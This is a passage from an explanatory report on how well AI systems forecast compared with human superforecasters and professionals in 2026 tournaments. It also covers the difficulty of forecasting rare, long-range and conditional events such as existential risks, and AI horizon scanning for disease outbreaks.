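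Individual professionals looked stronger than their team's narrow win suggests. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring. Only four did in the summer, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more, because the professionals could read each other's reasoning and so may have disagreed less.

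In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but the gap closed sooner. However, the projection accompanied a leaderboard of models that all used one standard prompt, and those models lag behind the best developers' systems.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anybody can enter the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reported that in the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. On 5 September an AI won for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been aboard a particular ship.

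Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This could mean that good forecasting systems are now cheap to build, or that fifty questions are too few to rank good systems correctly. Preseen did not make the top five that season, even though one of its developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

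Profits like these are evidence of accuracy, and Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a final test because a system can't make money by copying the market. But people mostly hear about the spectacular cases. FutureSearch's 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio is more typical and much harder to distinguish from luck.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares AI's recent tournament successes to "exhibition results" and questions whether they show that AI forecasts as well as humans do. That doubt seems right for the Cup, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world and their total prize pool was $5,000.

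### Why the three results differ

AI systems did best against the least organised human forecasters. They won the Cup against whoever chose to enter, matched the median of superforecasters who had worked largely alone, and finished slightly behind a team of professionals who could talk to each other. The differences are small enough to be due to luck, but the order is what we would expect if team discussion helps.

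The Cup also gives entrants more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which favours anyone who answers early and keeps updating for months. Bots can do this more easily than people, since they can recheck every question daily. FutureEval gives bots less of this advantage because it scores only the forecasts in place when a question closes.

FutureEval also uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes overconfidence about unlikely events far more than the Brier score does. If professionals give an event a 2% chance and the bots give it 0.1%, the bots gain 1.9 points if it doesn't happen and lose 300 if it does, so one such loss cancels 156 gains. Under the Brier score, the bots' penalty when the event happens would be only 0.04 larger than the professionals'.

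In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concluded that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions, giving ForecastBench and the Cup as examples. The FutureEval results are much stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

### Objections to the ForecastBench result

The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical method for making this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer a continuous competition.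 FutureEval already uses fresh human forecasts each season, and its results are similar to the institute's. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's professionals as winning every round by a large margin, but that margin had almost disappeared in the spring results, which were published in September.

Its second objection is that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. Taking the median of many forecasts provides some of the benefit of a team, but not what people learn from arguing. Metaculus's professionals could argue with each other, and still finished about level with the bots. The point about updating is harder to dismiss, because a client who hires superforecasters for several months gets revised forecasts throughout, and neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval measures those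 revisions. The Cup does, and AI won it, but against weaker opponents.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgement. For example, a forecaster could rely largely on sports data to predict whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and on climate data to predict whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Governments tend to ask about new situations with little data. This is a good reason not to extend the claim of parity to their questions, but it doesn't cast doubt on the scores themselves.

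### How far copying the market price would get

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and asks whether today's top entrants are also mostly copying. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what an entrant would score if it only copied the prices.

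The calculation follows the benchmark's published code. For each question, the program takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The average of these differences is the adjusted score, and a negative one means that the forecaster beat the market. Subtracting the market's score is how the institute compares people and systems that answered different questions, since a hard question is usually hard for the market too. The program then adds a constant C, the market's average Brier score over all the market questions, and converts the total to the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

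Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. On the 57 of their market questions that had been settled, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding C to this gives 0.0596, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. An entrant that copies the market price does slightly worse than the market on the due date, because the price that entrants see is ten days old. Over 3,175 questions, the old price had a Brier score 0.0076 higher than the newer one.

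| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 0 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

The formula reproduces the institute's published scores of 75.6 and 76.6, which is good evidence that Dominus has understood the current method. That method is newer than Karger and colleagues' original design, which used plain Brier scores. The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because entrants with tools can look up recent information, so 72.26 may be a fairer benchmark than 70.93 for a system that can search the web in the last 24 hours. Cassi's system beats that benchmark by 4.3 points, so it seems to do more than copy that price.

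Of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price, barely above the 50 for always guessing 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but the price alone would have scored higher. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

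Tested separately, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market by more than luck would easily explain, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that these p-values don't need correcting for multiple comparisons because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were always the standard of comparison, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

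Cassi's ranking above the superforecasters is weak evidence that it is more accurate, because their adjusted scores differ by 0.0047 and each has a margin of error of about 0.017. The comparison also assumes that beating the markets was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. It would understate Cassi's skill if traders have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps by using AI themselves, and overstate it if the newer markets are less accurate.

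Index scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' forecasts did not change between April and August, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average market question had become harder and C had risen.

A Financial Times backtest, summarised by Good Judgment, suggests that some AI systems still rely heavily on markets. An AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 about as well as the market did, and its written reasoning for one decision shows heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve did cut rates. But it makes only about eight of these decisions a year, so a few bold forecasts could determine which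 forecaster appears more accurate.

### Whether accuracy has a ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", do not expect it to forecast much better than trained people, because they think events contain uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the stated probability and p is the true chance. A better forecaster can reduce only the first term, the squared gap between q and p. If good human forecasters have already made that gap small, AI can improve on them only slightly.

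In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves agrees with them about forecasting. He and his colleagues once compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and box-office takings, and the markets were only slightly more accurate. He thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and expects AI to become no more than slightly better than people at forecasting. But he rejects the larger conclusion that AI will therefore be a normal technology, because he thinks forecasting is an exception and AI will eventually far surpass people at most other things.

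Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he replies that sports are a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's sports data, the markets beat a guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on questions that are mostly about geopolitics.

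A deeper problem for the ceiling argument is that p depends on what a forecaster could know. A coin toss stays at 50% for everybody, but someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be nearly certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. The apparent ceiling has also risen before. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

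Alexander makes three guesses at how much room is left for AI to improve on the best human forecasters. He assumes it will improve on them by as much as markets improved on simple models, as an elite forecasting team called Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters, or as chess computers improved on grandmasters. If a market run by excellent human forecasters gave 50% to something that was going to happen, his three imagined AI systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that these are analogies with rough arithmetic behind them, but they show what he and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about. On FutureEval's scale, giving 54% instead of 50% is worth about 8 points, and giving 62% is worth about 21. A 21-point lead would put AI as far ahead of people as it was behind them in mid-2025.

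A lead of 8 points or more over a team of professionals, repeated for several seasons and on different kinds of question, would therefore refute the claim that AI must stay near the human level. Given the spring tournament's margin of error, one season would be enough to detect a lead of that size. Proving that a ceiling exists would be harder. If AI's lead stayed near zero for years while models kept improving at other tasks, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor, unless the professionals were keeping up by using the same AI systems. Many forecasters already use AI for research, so Metaculus would also need a group of professionals who work without it. The 2026 scores cannot settle the question, because even a system that will eventually surpass the professionals must first match them.

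## Forecasting events that are rare, distant or without precedent

AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, most of which concern elections, prices and other events with many precedents. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the benchmark's longer-range questions, which need more judgement, have not yet been resolved. Existential risks are even harder to forecast because any one of them is unlikely to strike in a given year, may be decades away and has never happened before. Governments also need to know how each of their options would change the danger, and the answer may depend heavily on how quickly AI improves, which forecasters have often misjudged.

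### Small probabilities

If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 1%, the error adds an average of (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to their Brier score on that question. Giving a fair coin a 50.9% chance of landing heads adds the same penalty, even though that error hardly matters and the first makes a disaster look ten times as likely as it is.

Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% also adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. This error is more dangerous because, if a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.5%, a forecast of 0.1% would lead officials to reject it wrongly. FutureEval's logarithmic rule penalises the error more heavily, but only if the disaster happens. Until then, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores better than one who correctly says 1%.

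Forecasts on enough questions would reveal the error. If 300 unrelated disasters each had a 1% chance of happening, about three would happen on average, and the chance of none happening would be about 5%. But nobody can assemble 300 unrelated threats to humanity's survival and observe the outcomes.

The wording of a question can also change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. Commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it was smaller among experts and superforecasters. Anyone can run a similar check on an AI system by asking for a percentage in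 one session and odds in another.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Researchers know little about how accurate long-range forecasts are because a proper experiment takes so long. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy looked at old predictions instead. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that many old forecasts are too vague to score, and others depend on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

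Tetlock asked precise questions in 1988 and 1997, and could score the longest-range answers only in 2022. Participants estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The questions covered things that change slowly but sometimes change, and excluded countries such as Iceland, for which the answer was obvious. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

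In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for other participants. On forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, the specialists easily beat a formula that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage (0.097 against 0.092 for other participants), and errors grew two and a half times as fast with each extra year on border questions as on nuclear ones.

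Some subjects therefore seem predictable decades ahead, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. All the changes in nuclear status came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a specialist who worried about just those three would have looked far-sighted over every forecast period. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a country had a 3% chance had to round it to zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues think the study is mainly useful for prompting better studies.

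People tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates over long periods. If nuclear war has a 1% chance every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, but some people assume it is still 1%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts directly about the risk of human extinction. They spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the median expert ended with a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds.

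The experts may have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Arguing in written comments probably didn't help people agree either. One participant recalled that they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the subject by then.

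The institute hoped that short-range questions would eventually show whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on those 38. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters held the same range of views as inaccurate ones, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer a 1% estimate of extinction risk to a 6% one.

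Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that continued on their existing trend. A formula that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction every time until extinction happened.

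Participants who were good at guessing what others would predict gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. The institute is studying whether that skill is an early sign of long-range accuracy. So far this is only a hope, because someone can understand other people's opinions well without knowing whether they are right. The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

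A minister deciding whether to sign a treaty needs conditional forecasts of the risk with and without it. Evaluators can score such a forecast only if its condition comes true. If governments sign one in 50 of the treaties in a set of forecasting questions, evaluators need about 50 questions to score a single forecast of what happens after signing.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in a test about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, apparently because the models had not fully grasped the concept. Researchers there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

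Even an accurate conditional forecast can give the minister bad advice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of possible futures contain a frightening AI accident and the rest are calm:

| | Frightening futures | Calm futures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all futures | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments sign the treaty | 40% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster with the treaty | 10% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster without the treaty | 20% | 4% |

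The treaty halves the risk in both kinds of future. But governments mostly sign it when they are frightened, so about nine in ten of the futures with a treaty are dangerous ones. The conditional forecasts come out the wrong way round:

Risk if governments sign = (0.3 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.02 × 2%) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 9.2%

Risk if they do not = (0.3 × 0.6 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.98 × 4%) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.98) = 7.3%

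Both numbers are correct, but a minister who took them as the effects of signing would refuse to sign. The causal effect is the difference between the risk if governments signed whether or not they were frightened and the risk if they never signed. The first is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%, and the second is 8.8%.

The calculation makes a separate forecast for each kind of future and weights it by how common that kind is. With ten yes-or-no factors instead of one, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of future. No human team would forecast them all, but an AI system could do so at fairly low cost. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, although nobody has published a test of how well it works. The method depends on listing every important factor that affects both the decision and the danger. If frightening accidents were missing from the list, the AI would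 again arrive at 9.2% and 7.3%.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

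The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Predicting faster change in every technology would have improved their AI forecasts but made their hydrogen forecast worse.

Some forecasters reply that these AI questions amount to one large miss, because faster progress raises all the scores together. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, it would be 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the corresponding maximum is 8.6%, or 1 in 12, which is ordinary bad luck.

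This reply is weaker if forecasters keep making the same mistake after seeing the earlier results. In the institute's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. Five months later, several systems were statistically level with that score but had not clearly beaten it, so the predicted dates may turn out to be only somewhat too late.

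Astral Codex Ten also cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. But a company's claim is not an accepted proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before awarding one. As of October 2026, it is too early to count the 5% forecast as a miss.

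Forecasters may be misjudging AI progress because their usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting it a little, suits most subjects but not this one. The people who predicted fast AI progress mostly reasoned instead from a theory that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Researchers at the institute told Scott Alexander that asking an AI forecaster to adopt such a view doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster raises all its estimates about AI without working out what else would follow.

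Better forecasts of AI progress might leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. The tournament participants who were most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. They disagreed about what very capable AI would do to people, and test scores provide little evidence about that.

### Checking forecasts against one another

An evaluator who cannot wait for outcomes can still check whether forecasts contradict each other. Suppose an AI system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. These probabilities cannot both be right, because anyone who could bet against the system at those odds would be guaranteed a profit. They could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans win. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay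 out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever wins.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into an automatic test. A program takes forecasting questions, writes logically related ones, gets a separate forecast for each and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Forecasts fail if they contradict each other at least as badly as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The team tried ten rules and measured how strongly violations of each one correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means the forecasters who broke the rule most were also the least accurate. The table gives four of the rules.

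| Rule | Correlation on questions from forecasting sites | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" fits with the separate forecasts for A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |

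The last rule looks most promising, and it tests the conditional reasoning needed for policy questions. But with ten rules and a small group of models, one rule might well score highly by luck. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did not improve accuracy.

Contradictions were very common in 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the first rule on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites. Newer systems do better, but *Telling the Future* (August 2026) found that they still sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

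A forecaster can pass many of these checks and still forecast poorly. Someone who answers 50% to every question obeys the first two rules perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts on related questions to make them more consistent, the adjusted forecasts broke the chosen rule less often but were not reliably more accurate. Developers who trained a model to be consistent could therefore make the checks useless as a test of forecasting skill without improving the forecasts.

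Consistency checks are good at catching definite mistakes in long-range forecasts. A system should not give extinction a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100, or give nuclear war a steady 1% chance a year and only 5% over a century. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028, so evaluators will be able to compare consistency with accuracy over several years. But the 1% and the 6% estimates of extinction can each belong to a consistent set of beliefs, so these checks cannot show which is more accurate.

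### Finding questions that settle sooner

Evaluators could also look for earlier events that should change a forecast of a distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions about such events to help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

A question is informative if its answer would substantially change someone's estimate of that risk. Suppose they put it at 5% and think an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event would raise their estimate to 15% and its absence would lower it to 2.5%, they will learn a lot by 2030. (The probability-weighted average is still 5%, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.) If the two estimates would instead be 5.4% and 4.9%, the question is hardly worth asking.

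Eight superforecasters supplied conditional forecasts for the new questions and for popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the new questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025), but it is based on only eight people's opinions.

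With trees like these, people know what to watch for, and forecasters have to commit in advance to how they would change their estimates. Someone who said in 2023 that a certain event would triple their estimate of the risk will find it awkward to ignore the event if it happens. The tree cannot show that tripling was the right response, because that is another conditional forecast about 2100, which nobody can score.

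### Models trained only on old text

Unlike people today, a language model trained only on text from before 1997 would not know what happened afterward. It could answer Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders, and evaluators could immediately score its 25-year forecasts and compare them directly with those people made in 1997.

Ordinary backtests, such as those in Zou, Xiao and colleagues' *Forecasting Future World Events* (2022), only restrict the news a model can see. This is enough when the event happened after the model's training ended. To backtest a 25-year forecast, the model's training text also has to be at least 25 years old.

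Far less text survives in digital form from before 1997 than from after, so a model trained only on the earlier text would probably be weaker than current ones. Its failures might then reflect a lack of training data more than the difficulty of the questions. As in any backtest, later material can also leak in, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. Researchers also choose the questions with hindsight, so they may ask about the Soviet Union's collapse but not about the many collapses that seemed equally likely and never happened.

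The results would still come from a single history, in which humanity survived, so a model that always assigned extinction a probability of zero would score very well.

### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers can generate as many histories of a computer game as they want. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series in which several peoples build cities, develop technology and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen between turns 90 and 270. The program then continues the game and scores the forecasts immediately.

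Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. The average Brier score of nine selected models was 0.205 at 30 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. At 210 turns they did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%. Across 30 models, the correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench's database questions was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 for 150 turns and 0.48 for 210 turns. A model's record on short-range questions about the real world therefore predicts its accuracy in the game fairly well at short range but unreliably at long range.

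The models were also bad at anticipating ruin. They had to state an amount of money that a civilisation had only a 10% chance of falling below, but in the longest-range forecasts, about half of the civilisations fell below the stated amount.

Researchers can also test causal forecasts, because players can reload a saved game. Lee and colleagues changed one thing, such as making a civilisation a republic or giving it 500 gold, and then played on. Telling the models about the change brought their forecasts closer to the result on average, for all nine models and both kinds of change. But in a separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, telling the model about the real change of government sharply worsened its score, from 0.169 to 0.360. An empty condition made almost no difference, so the model was clearly reacting to the news.

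Lee and colleagues propose replaying a game many times from the same position, which could make it possible to test forecasts of small probabilities, at least for events inside the game. In 10,000 replays, an event would happen about 10 times if its chance were 0.1% and about 100 times if it were 1%, so evaluators could easily tell which forecast was right.

Freeciv has fixed rules, however, and its computer opponents follow simple programs. No player can invent a technology that the game's designers did not think of. There is also no good human standard yet. Ten volunteers tried 24 of the questions, and their combined forecast was no better than giving every possible answer equal probability. A model that failed at causal questions in the game probably should not be trusted on harder ones outside it, but success in the game would be much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted.

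### A treaty to slow AI, and a catastrophe by 2100

People already ask AI systems about existential risks without waiting for such tests. On Alexander's question about a treaty between the United States and China, for example, FutureSearch's system answered 1% and Preseen's answered 2.2%. If 1% were right, Preseen's answer would worsen its Brier score by only 0.000144 on average, so its record on ordinary questions is almost no help in judging which number is better. The chance of a treaty may depend heavily on AI progress. If AI advances faster than the forecasts assume, and frightens governments, both forecasts are probably too low.

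Neither forecast is enough to judge whether campaigning for the treaty is worthwhile, although Alexander's first reaction to the numbers was alarm. The value of a campaign depends on how much it would raise the chance of a treaty and how much the treaty would then reduce the danger. Suppose a campaign raised the chance from 1% to 1.5%, and the treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 0.5% of two percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 800,000 lives on average. The campaign's effect on the chance of a treaty and the treaty's effect on the risk are both causal, and much harder to estimate than the chance that two governments sign the treaty.

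Metaculus's tool Autocast forecasts almost any question a user types in. On a livestream, the writer Richard Hanania and Sylvain Chevalier, Metaculus's director of product, used it to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A forecast on this question is hard to score, because confirming that the answer is no will take more than 70 years, and a yes would leave far fewer people to score it.

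An AI system that searches the web for this question is likely to find the tournament's results and other published estimates. Its answer may be mostly a summary of what people already believe, including the disagreement between 1% and 6%. A user can check by asking for its sources and seeing which estimates it used. The user can also test whether the system's answers are consistent by asking for the risk by 2050, the risk that AI kills everyone, and each answer in odds as well as percentages. If the risk by 2050 is higher than the risk by 2100, or the odds and percentages differ by a factor of a thousand, the user has a good reason to ignore the number.

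## Looking for risks that nobody has asked about

An AI forecaster can estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 because somebody thought to ask about it. In the autumn of 2019, somebody would have had to suspect that there was a new virus in Wuhan before asking how far it would spread.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of important developments. Specialists call these signs weak signals because each is easy to dismiss. According to *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025), health services use the technique to spot new medicines and devices before they reach the market. Searching for catastrophes involves the same work, but they are much rarer.

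### From a news report to a question

The search starts with scanning sources, and disease surveillance has the most developed tools for this. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* compares three of them. HealthMap, from Boston, collects news, official reports, blogs and eyewitness accounts, and sorts them with a statistical filter. The Canadian system BlueDot adds airline ticket data and reports of animal and plant disease, processes text in 65 languages and has people moderate the results. EPIWATCH runs more than 4,000 search terms through Google News.

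The next step is to group reports about the same event. Six stories about pneumonia in one city could mean six unrelated patients, one outbreak, or one story that five newspapers copied. A program that counts the copies as separate evidence will greatly overestimate the evidence for an outbreak.

Someone then has to propose a mechanism by which the signal could lead to serious harm. An unexplained pneumonia becomes a global danger if it passes between people and travellers carry it abroad. *An Analysis of Body Language of Patients Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers working with BlueDot examined the role of travel by listing the top 20 destinations for people flying out of Wuhan.

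People can use a proposed mechanism to write questions that a forecaster can answer. They could test whether the disease passes between people by asking "Will any health worker who treated these patients fall ill by 15 January?", and whether it spreads beyond China by asking "Will a hospital outside China confirm a case by 31 January?"

No team can follow up every question, so somebody has to rank them and pass the most important to people who can act. Ranking by probability alone would put familiar problems first. A 20% chance of an event that kills 100 people means 20 deaths on average, while a 0.1% chance of one that kills a million means 1,000. Moving a question up the list also makes sense if checking it takes little time or money.

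### Automatic question writing

Researchers have tested the question-writing step more thoroughly than the step of proposing mechanisms. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch produced its 1,499 questions. For each news article or revenue forecast, one agent did web research and drafted questions, 14,073 in all, and another gave them precise resolution criteria. Other agents graded each question on quality, clarity and whether an AI system could find the answer later. The program kept only questions with top marks on all three and then removed duplicates, which left about one in nine.

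A professional forecaster checked 100 of the remaining questions and found that three had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate a flaw rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The rate for questions people have written for Metaculus is about 8%. AI agents later determined the answers and got four of the 100 wrong. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues found an error rate below 5% when they used AI to confirm the answers to questions written from news articles.

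Outside forecasters were less impressed with the choice of questions. They accepted about three-quarters of a sample of 149, and rejected 8% as flawed and 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

The system also depends on the texts people give it. When Bosse and colleagues asked models to come up with topics themselves, the models tended to repeat the same ones. Paleka and colleagues dealt with this problem by supplying tags such as "Brazil" and "NBA". News articles provide more variety, but the questions then tend to be about events already in the news. FutureSearch's set has 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours current affairs over science and technology. A system like this could have written good questions about Wuhan once the first reports of an outbreak appeared, but probably not a month earlier.

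### Who noticed the outbreak in Wuhan

On the evening of 30 December 2019, the New York epidemiologist Marjorie Pollack received an email linking to a Chinese forum post about a notice from Wuhan's health agency. The post read in part "Unexplained pneumonia???" Pollack is deputy editor of ProMED, a volunteer programme that reports on emerging diseases, and she put a team to work on it. According to PBS's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*, HealthMap sent a terse automatic alert four hours after she started, and ProMED's more detailed report followed about 30 minutes later.

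In *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases*, Valentin, Mercier and colleagues (2020) instead rank ProMED as the earliest of the three systems they studied, one day ahead of the official notification. Whichever system was first, its lead was short and came from quickly passing on information Wuhan's health agency already had.

BlueDot is known for its early warning of the coronavirus outbreak, which it sent to clients on 31 December. *Coronaviruses and SARS-COV-2* gives the same date for when the World Health Organization's China office learned of the cases. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI*, a 2025 review, credits BlueDot with notifying clients about a week before officials acknowledged a new coronavirus. That week's lead exists only if we count to early January, when Chinese scientists isolated the virus.

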